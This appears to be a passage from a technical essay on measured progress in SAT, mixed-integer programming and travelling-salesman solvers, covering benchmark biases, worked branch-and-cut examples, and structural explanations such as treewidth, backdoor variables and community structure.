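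The results also give some idea of how much individual components help. GRASP learned clauses, but on the 2022 set it solved fewer formulas than two backtracking solvers without learning, from 1992 and 1995, which solved 14 and 24. Learning apparently helped on formulas of this kind only once a solver could propagate efficiently, as Chaff could. Simplification seems to have helped on some formulas and not others. On the 2022 set, a 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 formulas by itself and 148 with the simplifier SatELite, but on the 2023 set it solved 110 either way.

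Biere and colleagues made the comparison partly to rebut the claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough for almost two decades. They attribute this view to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, the creators of GRASP. The table does show progress, since the 2008 solver left 210 formulas of the 2022 set unsolved and the 2021 solver left 116. But most of the gains after 2008 came from a series of modest improvements, and none compares with the rise from 47 to 190 solved formulas in the seven years before.

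The measured progress depends on the formulas used for testing. Kissat-MAB solved six times as many formulas as Chaff on the 2022 set, but only 2.3 times as many on the anniversary set. Many anniversary formulas date from years when the organisers wanted challenges suited to much weaker solvers, so old solvers do better on them.

Faster computers have helped too. In a 2020 "time leap" experiment, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware. In their 2023 article with Daniel Le Berre, they report that new hardware makes old solvers faster, but that better algorithms account for most of the progress. A faster machine speeds up every search by about the same factor, whereas a learned clause or a broken symmetry can make most of the search unnecessary.

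### What more cores add

The SAT Competition, which researchers have held in most years since 2002, has a main track for solvers that run on a single core, a parallel track for one large machine and a cloud track for many machines. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, the German research group behind MallobSat, gives how many formulas the best solver in each track solved in July 2026. MallobSat won the parallel track and was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track.

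| Track | Cores | Time limit per formula | Maximum core-seconds per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 | 301 |

SAtRes does not give the total number of formulas. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* called for 300 to 600, so the main-track winner may have solved between 46% and 92%. The previous year, the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, with the same limit of 5,000 seconds, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. The parallel winner solved 337, or 84%, in up to 1,000 seconds each.

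In the 2026 results, MallobSat solved only one more formula with 800 cores than with 32, but this understates the benefit of the extra cores because the 800-core version had a time limit of 200 seconds instead of 1,000. MallobSat used the same configuration in both tracks. If the extra cores sped up every formula by the same factor, that factor would have to be about five or more for the 800-core version to solve as many formulas as the 32-core version. Perfect scaling would give a factor of 25. The number of solved formulas rises slowly as the time limit increases, so the results don't show where between these figures the true speed-up lies. They also don't show how many formulas 800 cores would solve in 1,000 seconds.

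Comparing the main and parallel tracks is harder still, because they differed in more than the number of cores. Main-track solvers had 32 gigabytes of memory and had to prove their "unsatisfiable" answers, while parallel-track solvers had 256 gigabytes and did not need to provide proofs. The software also differed. MallobSat ran several simplifiers at once and passed results from one to another, as Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*. Software clearly mattered within the parallel track, where MallobSat solved 300 formulas and the runner-up solved 282 under the same conditions, only six more than the best single-core solver.

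Extra cores bring less than proportional gains partly because a CDCL search is hard to divide. If each core searched a separate part of the space, a clause learned in one part might make the work in several others pointless. MallobSat therefore runs many nearly identical searches on the whole formula, with different random choices, and shares useful learned clauses between them. According to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), the program had scored best in every cloud track since 2020.

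### Which formulas the record leaves out

Organisers and participants choose the competition formulas to be difficult but not hopeless, so the results do not estimate how often SAT solvers succeed in industry. SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* requires each main-track team to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten must be formulas that MiniSat cannot solve in a minute but the team's own solver can solve in an hour.

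Leaving out easy formulas makes solvers look worse than they are in everyday use. A chip company might run thousands of checks a day that take a few seconds each, and none of them would meet the rule. *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (Roussel, 2026) reports that a related competition, for pseudo-Boolean problems (inequalities over true-or-false variables), also limited the number of easy instances in its 2026 selection.

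Leaving out hopeless formulas makes solvers look better, but 62 of the 400 formulas in the 2025 set had no known answer when the organisers compiled it. Future sets may include fewer very large formulas, because several runs crashed that year for lack of memory, and Codel and colleagues asked whether to limit the size of formulas or provide more memory.

Because the formulas change every year, even large improvements in solvers don't necessarily raise the share solved. *SAT-ACT* found that CaDiCaL failed to solve 411 of the 1,200 main-track formulas from 2023 to 2025, about a third, with or without the trained guidance. People assembled these formulas to test solvers like CaDiCaL, so the result doesn't mean that a third of useful formulas are intractable.

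Teams can also influence the rankings through the formulas they submit. The winner of the 2023 competition, SBVA-CaDiCaL, adds new variables as described above. It solved 53 more formulas from the 2023 set than the previous year's winner, but nine fewer from the 2022 set. Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted formulas, including hash collisions and pigeonhole problems (fitting n + 1 pigeons into n holes, one to a hole), that suited such techniques. Their results show that the choice of formulas affected older solvers too. CaDiCaL's 2019 version solved 15 fewer formulas than the 2022 winner on the 2022 set, but 24 more on the 2023 set.

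A more important selection happens before anyone writes a formula, when engineers choose which questions to encode. Suppose a company has 100 questions about its designs. Its engineers don't encode 40 of them, because solvers have never finished on similar ones, and a solver answers 54 of the other 60. The solver has succeeded on 90% of the formulas, but the company has answers to only 54% of its questions. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Engineers may also redesign a chip to make it easier to verify, as Lipton's post suggested.

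Competition organisers and entrants acknowledge such biases. In October 2025 a panel at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, observed that benchmarks often come from areas where existing tools already perform well, or from a small group of contributors. Such benchmarks may not represent real tasks, and developers who see them repeatedly may tune their solvers to them. The panel's recommendations include publishing complete results, with the failures (Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*). At the same seminar Daniel Le Berre started an initiative, My Solver Times Out, to make it easier to contribute benchmark formulas.

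These selection effects limit what the record can show about AI. The record is good evidence that clever people have repeatedly found ways to solve formulas that earlier programs could not solve on the same hardware. It is much weaker evidence about questions that nobody has tried to encode, some of which a more capable agent might well want to ask.

### Worst-case theory and exponential blow-up

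Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who works on logic and verification, argued in 2014 that worst-case analysis explains very little about how algorithms behave on real instances. Theorists had proved that existing SAT algorithms need exponential time on certain families of formulas, but engineers went on solving large formulas of other kinds. He thought average-case theory offered engineers little guidance either, and called for a new theory of complexity in practice. Vardi was equally critical of the way engineers invented heuristics and tested them on benchmarks. He said nobody understood why the successful combinations of heuristics worked, or why solvers did poorly in some areas.

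Practitioners do encounter exponential growth in solving time. A standard example is checking that two differently designed multiplication circuits always give the same result. The formula grows only moderately with each extra input bit, but the time a CDCL solver needs can rise so steeply that a slightly wider multiplier is out of reach. Fichte and colleagues, who celebrate the success of SAT solvers, also warn that the solvers may fail to answer within a reasonable time and that they perform poorly on certain random and cryptographic formulas.

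Vardi's view is compatible with these reports, because he denied only that worst-case theorems help much in predicting when solvers fail. Lower bounds for particular families of formulas are more informative than NP-hardness, but they apply to particular proof methods. For example, pigeonhole formulas have no short resolution proofs, so a solver limited to resolution takes exponential time on them. A solver that adds suitable new variables or breaks the symmetry between the pigeons can refute the same formulas quickly.

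## Integer programming and route planning: the record of solvers

Resolution needs exponentially long proofs to refute the pigeonhole formulas, but adding linear inequalities refutes them easily. Take 101 pigeons and 100 holes, and let a variable be 1 if a given pigeon goes in a given hole and 0 if it doesn't. Every pigeon needs a hole, so the variables must add up to at least 101. No hole takes more than one pigeon, so they add up to at most 100. This contradiction would arise even if the variables could take fractional values. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) rely on this kind of reasoning, so they succeed and fail on different instances from SAT solvers.

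### Branch and cut on a small example

Suppose a workshop makes tables and benches. A table takes 2 hours and 5 planks and earns €50. A bench takes 2 hours and 2 planks and earns €35. The workshop has 9 hours and 16 planks. If it makes x tables and y benches, the task is to make 50x + 35y as large as possible, subject to

- 2x + 2y ≤ 9
- 5x + 2y ≤ 16

where x and y are whole numbers and neither is negative.

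The solver first *relaxes* the problem by dropping the whole-number requirement. This leaves a linear program, which the simplex method solves quickly despite its exponential worst case. The solution is 2⅓ tables and 2⅙ benches, earning €192.50. The fractions make this plan unusable, but its earnings are still useful as an upper limit for whole-number plans.

Next the solver adds a *cut*, a constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the fractional one doesn't. Halving the first constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5, and since x + y is a whole number, it can be at most 4. With this cut, the relaxation gives 2⅔ tables and 1⅓ benches, and the bound falls to €180.

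Then the solver *branches* on the number of tables, which is either at most 2 or at least 3. In the first case the relaxation gives 2 tables and 2 benches, a whole-number plan worth €170. In the second it gives 3 tables and half a bench, worth €167.50. No plan in the second branch can beat €170, so the solver discards that branch, and the first plan is optimal.

Without the cut, a basic solver that branched on the tables first would have created eight branches instead of two. Branch and bound is the main component of all modern MILP solvers, according to Scavuzzo et al. When cuts are added, it is called *branch and cut*.

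Once the solver has found a plan, it has both that plan's value and a bound on what any other plan could achieve. The difference between the two is the *optimality gap*. When the solver had found the €170 plan but had not yet examined the second branch, the bound was €180, so the gap was €10, or about 6%. A user who accepts a 6% gap can stop the search at that point.

### Why the number of variables matters so little

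A relaxation is *tight* if its bound is close to the true optimum. Assigning 1,000 workers to 1,000 jobs at the lowest cost takes a million variables, but the relaxation of this problem always has a whole-number optimum. The simplex method finds it, so the solver never has to branch.

Robert Jeroslow published an example of the opposite kind in 1974. With 101 variables that can each be 0 or 1, it asks for

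2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₁₀₁ = 101.

An equation that sets twice a sum of 0–1 variables equal to 101 has no solution, because the left side is even. The relaxation, which allows fractions, does have solutions, and it still has them after the solver has fixed any 50 of the variables. Branching alone therefore needs at least 2⁵¹ branches, or about two million billion. A single cut proves that no solution exists, because dividing the equation by 2 gives a sum of 50.5, which whole numbers can't reach.

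Some small, hard instances have no such easy cut. A *market split* problem asks how to divide a company's retailers between two divisions so that each division gets an exact share of the sales of every product. The relaxation can give half of each retailer to each division, so its bound gives almost no information. One such instance, with about 70 retailers and eight products, is in the public library MIPLIB, which did not list it as solved until 2024.

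### How much faster the solvers have become

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, made many of the early measurements of solver speed. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews them. For linear programs, Bixby estimated that machines and algorithms had each become about a thousand times faster, so a model that might have taken a year to solve ten years earlier took less than 30 seconds by about 2001. For MILP, Bixby and colleagues compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX on 758 instances. The newer version was about 12 times as fast on average, and 528 times as fast on the instances that had taken the older one more than 27 hours.

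Estimates over longer periods differ widely. Andrea Lodi found a speed-up of 68 between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, while *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of 780,000 for MILP solvers between 1991 and 2015, excluding gains from faster machines. The eight extra years explain some of the difference, but the treatment of instances that the old solver never finished probably explains more, because nobody knows how long it would have taken. Commercial interest may also play a part. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed one 21-year benchmark and had an incentive to show large progress, though the paper adds that the benchmark's time limit probably made the estimate too low.

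Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each period on each instance. Both generations could solve 105 of the 339 MILP instances within a day. On these, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast, which amounts to a speed-up of 22% a year from better algorithms. To measure the hardware separately, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms and hardware together therefore made solving these instances about 1,000 times as fast.

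They also showed that the method of counting can easily inflate such figures. The table shows the "speed-up" calculated from their results on 240 MIPLIB instances, for different time limits and different weights for unsolved instances.

| Time limit | Unsolved counts as the limit | Unsolved counts as 10 times the limit | Unsolved counts as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
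| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The number of instances that became solvable is harder to manipulate. Even on the modern computer, none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 instances within a day. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers much less. Most instances either took them less than two hours or remained unsolved after a day, and only 14 fell in between. With a two-hour limit, a machine 12 times as fast would therefore have let them solve only those 14 more.

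The new solvers improved most on instances where they avoided much of the search. The number of subproblems fell from 687,056 to 915 on an instance called bell5, and from 16,768 to one on another called cap6000. Koch and colleagues write that most of the new methods either exploit special structure in the instances or fix a weakness on a particular class of problems. They also warn that each new idea helps a smaller share of instances than the last.

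Tuning solvers on MIPLIB exaggerates their progress, while the shortage of models that current solvers can't handle hides some of it. SAT benchmarks have the same two biases.

### MIPLIB and its open instances

Bixby, E. A. Boyd and R. R. Indovina created MIPLIB in 1992 because researchers needed access to real-world instances. For the sixth edition, MIPLIB 2017, the organisers selected 1,065 instances from 5,721 submissions, according to *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026). Koch and colleagues used a subset of 240 instances, intended for comparing solvers, that includes only instances at least one solver could already solve.

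MIPLIB labels an instance in its full collection "easy" if an off-the-shelf solver can solve it within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, "hard" if someone has solved it with longer runs, special hardware or special algorithms, and "open" if nobody has reported solving it. Judging by the length of the lists MIPLIB published in January 2026, about 70% of the instances are easy, 10% are hard and 20%, or roughly 220, are open. Roughly 330 were open when the edition came out in November 2018.

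An earlier edition, MIPLIB 2003, was solved faster. When it appeared, 35 of its 60 instances were open, and by the end of 2010 only four were, according to *MIPLIB 2010*. Koch and colleagues still listed a handful as unsolved in 2022. As in the SAT Competition, the share left unsolved depends partly on which instances the organisers choose.

In June 2019 MIPLIB recorded an instance that someone had settled with a rigorous mathematical proof and no additional software. The labels on instances can be wrong. One instance had the label "infeasible", meaning that no solution exists, until someone found a solution in 2023. MILP solvers normally calculate with rounded numbers and, unlike SAT solvers in competitions, don't usually produce a proof that a simpler program can check.

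### Finding a tour and proving it shortest

The travelling salesman problem has the best-documented record of any MILP problem, partly because the same instances have stayed in use for decades. In 2025 a team found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes just over 178 days. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes it as the largest road-map instance solved to proven optimality. The instance has 3.4 billion possible links between bars, and each link is a variable.

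One program found the tour and another proved that it was optimal. Keld Helsgaun's program LKH starts with a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few links with others that make the tour shorter. It is a heuristic, so it can't prove that a tour is the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour only 0.09% longer than the shortest. A day later, after merging 47 tours, he had the shortest one, though nobody knew that yet. The whole computation took three months and about 44 years of processor time, nearly all of it for the proof.

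The proof came from Concorde, a branch-and-cut program for this problem. Its relaxation gives every link a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link. The values of the links at each stop must add up to 2, because the tour arrives once and leaves once. For any group containing some but not all of the stops, the values of the links leading out must add up to at least 2, which prevents the solution from splitting into separate loops. The length of the shortest fractional solution is a lower bound on the length of every tour.

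In a small example, six towns lie on a ring-shaped canal, three on each bank. Each town faces another across a 1 km bridge and is 10 km by road from each of the other two on its own bank. The best fractional solution uses all three bridges and half of each of the six roads, and totals 33 km. A real tour that crosses each bridge once ends on the opposite bank from where it started and has to cross a fourth time, so the shortest tour is 34 km. Every round trip crosses the canal an even number of times, and a cut based on this fact raises the bound to 34 km, which proves that tour optimal without branching.

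Concorde adds many cuts of this and other kinds, and branches when they stop helping. A good tour from LKH speeds up the proof, because Concorde can discard any branch whose bound shows that it can't contain a shorter tour. The Waterloo group has solved five large road-map instances with these methods:

| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems | Total processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
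| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean instance has 65% more stops than the American one but needed only about one four-hundredth as many subproblems. The team had spent longer on cuts to tighten the relaxation, and compared 16 ways of branching before each split. They say they may have been lucky with this instance, since it was not practical to repeat such long computations on others.

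The largest of these records by number of stops is older. In April 2006 the group solved an instance with 85,900 points from chip manufacturing, after about 136 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. The log shows that most of this time went to the end of the proof. In December 2004 a run that used 270 days of processor time left a gap of 0.0209%, and closing it took another 126 years. One run alone used 21 years and still left a gap of 0.0007%.

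### What is left for a better agent to gain

The computing time in these proofs went into establishing that the tours were optimal, and the tours hardly changed. For a more capable agent, the gap between the best known tour and the proven lower bound therefore matters more than whether the instance has been solved. The World tour of 1,904,711 cities, Gwern's example of a nearly optimal answer, remains unsolved. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports a best known tour of about 7,515,756 km and a lower bound of about 7,512,218 km, established with Concorde in 2007, which leaves a gap of 0.0471%. Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour by 44 metres in October 2025, and all the improvements since December 2003 add up to 598 km, or 0.008% of the length. Even a perfect agent could save at most another 3,538 km, and perhaps far less, because the shortest possible tour may be longer than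 the lower bound.

A 19,402-point industrial instance from chip design, dating from 2002, is in the same position. The University of Waterloo's *FNC19402* lists it as open, with a best tour of 59,287 units and a lower bound of 59,275. No agent, however capable, can shorten this tour by more than 12 units, or 0.02%. A better agent might prove optimality with much less computing, but any reduction in tour length would hardly matter to a chip manufacturer.

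These limits apply to the problem as written down. If the travel times in a delivery company's model are off by 1%, that error is about 20 times the gap on the World tour. An agent could then gain more by correcting the data or questioning which stops the route needs than by searching for a better order.

Much better solutions may exist where the gap is wide. In maritime inventory routing, a company decides which ships should carry how much of a product between which ports, so that no port runs out of stock or storage space. MIRPLib, a library of these problems, reported in November 2018 that leading commercial solvers still performed poorly on its two main groups of instances without help from purpose-built algorithms. MIPLIB listed four instances from these groups as open, and the solutions it reported were "vastly inferior" to those MIRPLib already had, which specialists had found with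 methods designed for the problem.

MIPLIB's records contain similar jumps. For a school timetabling instance called kosova1, the best known score, where lower is better, fell from 357 to 293 and then, by 2024, to 6. Another instance's best score fell from about 16.5 million to 6.5 million. In November 2019 the library added the first solutions for five instances. Until an instance has a known solution, there is no gap to measure.

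Even when the gap is wide, the best known solution may already be optimal, with a relaxation too loose to prove it, as in a market split. The only way to find out is to tighten the bound or find a better solution. AI agents have begun to find better solutions. *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports new best solutions for 31 of 60 open MIPLIB instances.

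## Measurements of structure in industrial formulas

The usual explanation for the success of SAT solvers is that industrial formulas have structure, meaning regularities that come from the circuits, programs and plans they describe. This explains little without specifying which regularities matter. A complete explanation requires a property that most industrial formulas have, and a proof that solvers are fast on every formula with that property. Researchers have been looking for such a property since the 1990s.

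### Two rules that shrink railway networks

The clearest success concerns a different NP-hard problem. In 1998 Karsten Weihe studied how to choose the fewest railway stations so that every train connection stops at one of them, which helps in deciding where to service trains. Weihe reduced the German network to a tiny remainder by applying two rules over and over:

- If every connection that stops at station A also stops at station B, delete A, because B is always at least as good a choice.
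- If connection 2 stops everywhere that connection 1 does, delete connection 2, because any choice that covers connection 1 covers it too.

Suppose line 1 stops at A, B and C, line 2 at B, C and D, and line 3 at D and E. The first rule deletes A because every line that serves A also serves B. For the same reason, it deletes B because of C, and E because of D. Line 1 now has only C, line 3 has only D, and line 2 has both. The second rule then deletes line 2, which leaves C and D as the answer without any search.

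Bläsius, Fischbeck and colleagues applied the rules to 12 real networks in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Data Reduction in Public Transportation Networks* (2019). The largest connected piece that remained in each network contained between 0.1% and 8.3% of the stations. The Swiss network shrank from 22,535 stations to about 380, and a German railway network shrank from 514 to one.

To find out why, Bläsius and colleagues generated artificial networks and varied how unevenly connections are spread over stations and how much stations that share one connection tend to share others, a property called locality. Both unevenness and locality helped, but locality mattered far more. The layout of the tracks hardly mattered. They proved that every connected track map without dead ends has one set of connections that the rules solve completely and another from which the rules delete nothing.

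The evidence for a link between locality and small remainders is experimental, but running the rules can show that a particular network is easy without a theorem.

SAT solvers also simplify formulas, but with much less consistent results. In *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, Mateescu (2011) found that the simplifier SatELite cut one industrial formula from 17,985 variables to 40, but another only from 676 to 675. Many formulas that a solver later finished still had tens of thousands of variables after simplification, so something else must explain why they were easy.

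### Treewidth

One candidate is that the variables in industrial formulas are linked in a simple pattern. A formula can be drawn as a network with a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. Suppose we remove the points one at a time, each time linking all the removed point's remaining neighbours to one another, and record the largest number of neighbours any point had when we removed it. The *treewidth* is the smallest value of this number over all orders of removal. A tree has treewidth 1, because we can always remove a point at the end of a branch, which has only one neighbour. A network of n points that are all linked to each other has treewidth n − 1.

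Small treewidth guarantees that a formula is easy to solve. Suppose each clause links a variable only to the next one in a long chain. A program can move along the chain and record, for each value of the current variable, whether some setting of the earlier variables satisfies all the clauses so far. This requires a table with only two entries at a time. For treewidth w, the table needs roughly 2^w entries, so the running time is exponential in w but proportional to the number of variables. With a million variables and a treewidth of 10, the program needs about a billion steps.

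Mateescu studied the treewidth of 287 of the 292 industrial formulas from the 2009 SAT Competition. Computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, so the study gives lower and upper bounds. It also reports the time taken by precosat, that year's winning solver.

| Formula | Variables | Treewidth | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ndhf_xits_22_SAT | 4,692 | 644 to 2,021 | 8 seconds |
| cmu-bmc-barrel6 | 2,306 | 218 to 307 | 2 seconds |
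| goldb-heqc-frg1mul | 3,230 | 45 to 125 | unsolved after 10,000 seconds |
| countbitsrotate032 | 8,527 | 36 to 159 | unsolved after 10,000 seconds |

The table method would need at least 2⁶⁴⁴ (about 10¹⁹⁴) entries for the first formula, so precosat must have benefited from something other than small treewidth. The two formulas it failed on certainly have smaller treewidths than the two it solved.

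Treewidth and running time can rise together within a single family of formulas. Precosat solved four formulas from the eq.atree.braun series in 33, 103, 780 and 4,653 seconds, and failed on the next one. The lower bound on treewidth rose from 24 to 37 over these five formulas. But the number of variables also rose, from 684 to 1,694, so the series doesn't show that treewidth made the later formulas harder.

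A formula with a large treewidth can also be easy to solve if setting one variable splits it into simple parts. For example, a formula might have a million variables in a square grid, plus an extra variable x. Clauses linking neighbours in the same row also contain x, and clauses linking neighbours in the same column also contain "not x". The treewidth is at least 1,000. Setting x to true satisfies all the row clauses and leaves 1,000 separate columns, each with treewidth 1. Setting x to false leaves only the rows. A solver that starts with x therefore has only two easy formulas to solve, while one that leaves x until last may take much longer.

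### Backdoors and heavy-tailed running times

The variable x in the grid is a backdoor of size one. *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) introduced the concept, which depends on a *sub-solver*, a fast method that solves some formulas and gives up on the rest. A set of variables is a backdoor if at least one way of setting them lets the sub-solver find a solution. It is a *strong* backdoor if the sub-solver can find a solution or prove that none exists whatever values the variables take. Unsatisfiable formulas can have only strong backdoors.

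In a formula that encodes a circuit, for example, the inputs are a strong backdoor, because once a solver has set them all, propagation determines the value of every internal wire. If the circuit has 30 inputs and 10,000 wires, a solver that guesses only the inputs has at most 2³⁰ cases to check, about a billion.

Williams and colleagues looked for backdoors in five satisfiable formulas by recording the fewest guesses a randomised solver had to make before its simplification step found a solution. A logistics planning formula with 6,783 variables and 437,431 clauses had a backdoor of only 12 variables, whose 4,096 possible settings a computer can try almost instantly. The largest backdoor they reported had 53 variables out of 8,704. Those 53 variables have about nine million billion settings, so the formula would not be easy to solve by brute force even if the backdoor were known.

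The solver also has to find the backdoor. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, far too many to try them all. But if the solver uses a rule that picks a backdoor variable with probability one half each time, it picks all 12 in a row about once in 4,096 attempts. Searching the settings of the chosen variables takes up to 4,096 trials per attempt, so the expected total is around 17 million trials. Williams and colleagues proved more generally that a solver with a suitable restart policy finds a solution in polynomial time if the backdoor grows no faster than log n and the rule's success probability doesn't shrink with n.

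Backdoors also help to explain why some runs of a randomised solver finish at once while others on the same formula take thousands of times as long. The running times are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a run longer than t falls only as a power of t instead of exponentially.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose each choice before the solver reaches the backdoor is wrong with probability one half, and each wrong choice doubles the work. A run then takes one unit of work with probability 1/2, two units with probability 1/4, four with probability 1/8 and so on. Each case adds half a unit to the average, so the average is infinite if the number of wrong choices is unlimited. If the solver restarts after each unit, it needs only two units on average. Williams and colleagues proved that small backdoors lead to heavy tails in a more general model of backtracking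 search. This also gives a reason for restarts, which solvers were already using.

The evidence from larger collections is less encouraging. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) measured several properties of about 7,000 formulas in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*. In the satisfiable application formulas for which they could compute a backdoor, it contained 3% of the variables on average. In a formula with 100,000 variables, that would be 3,000 variables, but the polynomial-time theorem requires a backdoor of around log n, which is about 17.

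For unsatisfiable formulas, they considered it infeasible to find useful bounds on strong backdoors. They therefore defined a less restrictive kind, which lets the solver learn clauses and restart but guess only backdoor variables. They proved that restarts can make such a backdoor exponentially smaller. The backdoors they found in application formulas contained 35% of the variables on average. These sizes are upper bounds because each comes from the clauses that a solver used in one run, and a much smaller backdoor may exist.

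### Community structure

*Community structure* concerns how all the variables in a formula group together, whereas backdoors concern only a few special variables. A formula has good community structure if its variables fall into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. One would expect this of a formula that describes a chip, because engineers build chips from modules.

The standard measure is *modularity*. Each way of grouping the points has a score, which is the fraction of links that lie inside groups minus the fraction expected if the links were random but each point kept its number of links. Modularity is the highest score any grouping achieves. When two triangles are joined by a single link, six of the seven links lie inside a triangle, and a random arrangement would be expected to put half of the links there, so the modularity is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Ten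 groups of equal size with no links between them have a modularity of 0.9.

*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) measured modularity in 18 families of formulas from the 2013 SAT Competition. Thirteen families averaged above 0.77, and formulas from hardware verification reached 0.97. Random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold scored between 0.15 and 0.19. However, high modularity did not distinguish the kinds of formulas that solvers find easy. The family based on the DES cipher averaged 0.95, more than the planning family, at 0.87.

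Ansótegui and colleagues grouped the variables of each formula into communities, ran MiniSat until it reached 100,000 conflicts, and then measured how well the original grouping fitted the formula with the learned clauses added. In the planning family, the modularity of this grouping fell from 0.85 to 0.42. Many of the learned clauses must therefore have linked variables from different communities, which suggests that the solver does not deal with one community at a time.

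Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that high modularity doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy. Their construction turns any formula into a highly modular one:

1. Add a new variable x, and for every pair of old variables y and z add the clause "x or y or z". Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. All its variables are now linked to one another.
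2. Make 100 copies of the result, with different variable names in each copy. No links join the copies, so the modularity is at least 0.99.

A fast solver for highly modular formulas could therefore solve every SAT formula quickly, so the restricted problem is NP-hard. The construction is artificial, since a person who noticed the copies would solve just one of them. So Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas in which most clauses stay within a community. If 90% of the clauses do and there are ten communities, the expected modularity is at least 0.8, about as high as in industrial formulas. They proved that unsatisfiable formulas of this kind almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs, and hence exponential time from a CDCL solver, if the number of communities is below about n^(1/10).

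For a million variables, n^(1/10) is about 4, ignoring constant factors. Ansótegui and colleagues measured industrial families that averaged between about 10 and 82 communities per formula. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such formulas at realistic sizes, but experiments by Mull and colleagues suggest that formulas with many more communities are also hard.

A large community can contain a hard random formula. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, tried to exclude this by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones until no further division raised the modularity. A formula has good hierarchical structure if the smallest communities are tiny, each community splits into only a few parts, and few links join those parts. In industrial formulas, the smallest communities were usually about the size of the longest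 clause or smaller.

Li and colleagues proved that strict enough limits on these quantities keep large *expanders* out of the network. An expander is a network in which every group containing up to half the points has many links to the rest, and the known proofs that random formulas are hard for resolution rely on this property. Excluding large expanders blocks the usual way of proving a formula hard but doesn't prove the formula is easy. They also constructed formulas that have good values on several of their measures but no resolution proofs of polynomial length.

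### How well these properties predict running time

A property might predict how long a solver takes even if no theorem links the two. Zulkoski and colleagues tested this by using each property to predict the logarithm of the running time of MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition. The table gives the share of the variation that each prediction accounted for (the adjusted R²), where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The predictions in every row but the last also use the numbers of variables and clauses. "Application" formulas come from many sources, while "Agile" formulas all come from SAGE, a program that searches for bugs in software.

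| Properties used | Application | Agile |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses only | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Backdoors for satisfiable formulas | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Treewidth (upper bound) | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Communities and modularity | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Variables with the same value in every solution | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.93 |

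The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Zulkoski and colleagues could compute some properties for only a minority of the formulas. But no property comes close to explaining the running times of application formulas, and even the best combination leaves 71% of the variation unexplained. The Agile results are higher, but formula size alone gives 0.84, because those formulas all come from one program and the larger ones take longer to solve.

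Measures of hierarchical structure did much better. Li and colleagues collected 10,869 formulas of five kinds: verification, Agile, cryptographic, random and "crafted" (built from mathematical puzzles). A machine-learning classifier using 49 measures, most of them based on the hierarchy, identified a formula's kind correctly more than 99% of the time. The same measures predicted the running time of the solver MapleSAT with an R² of 0.83.

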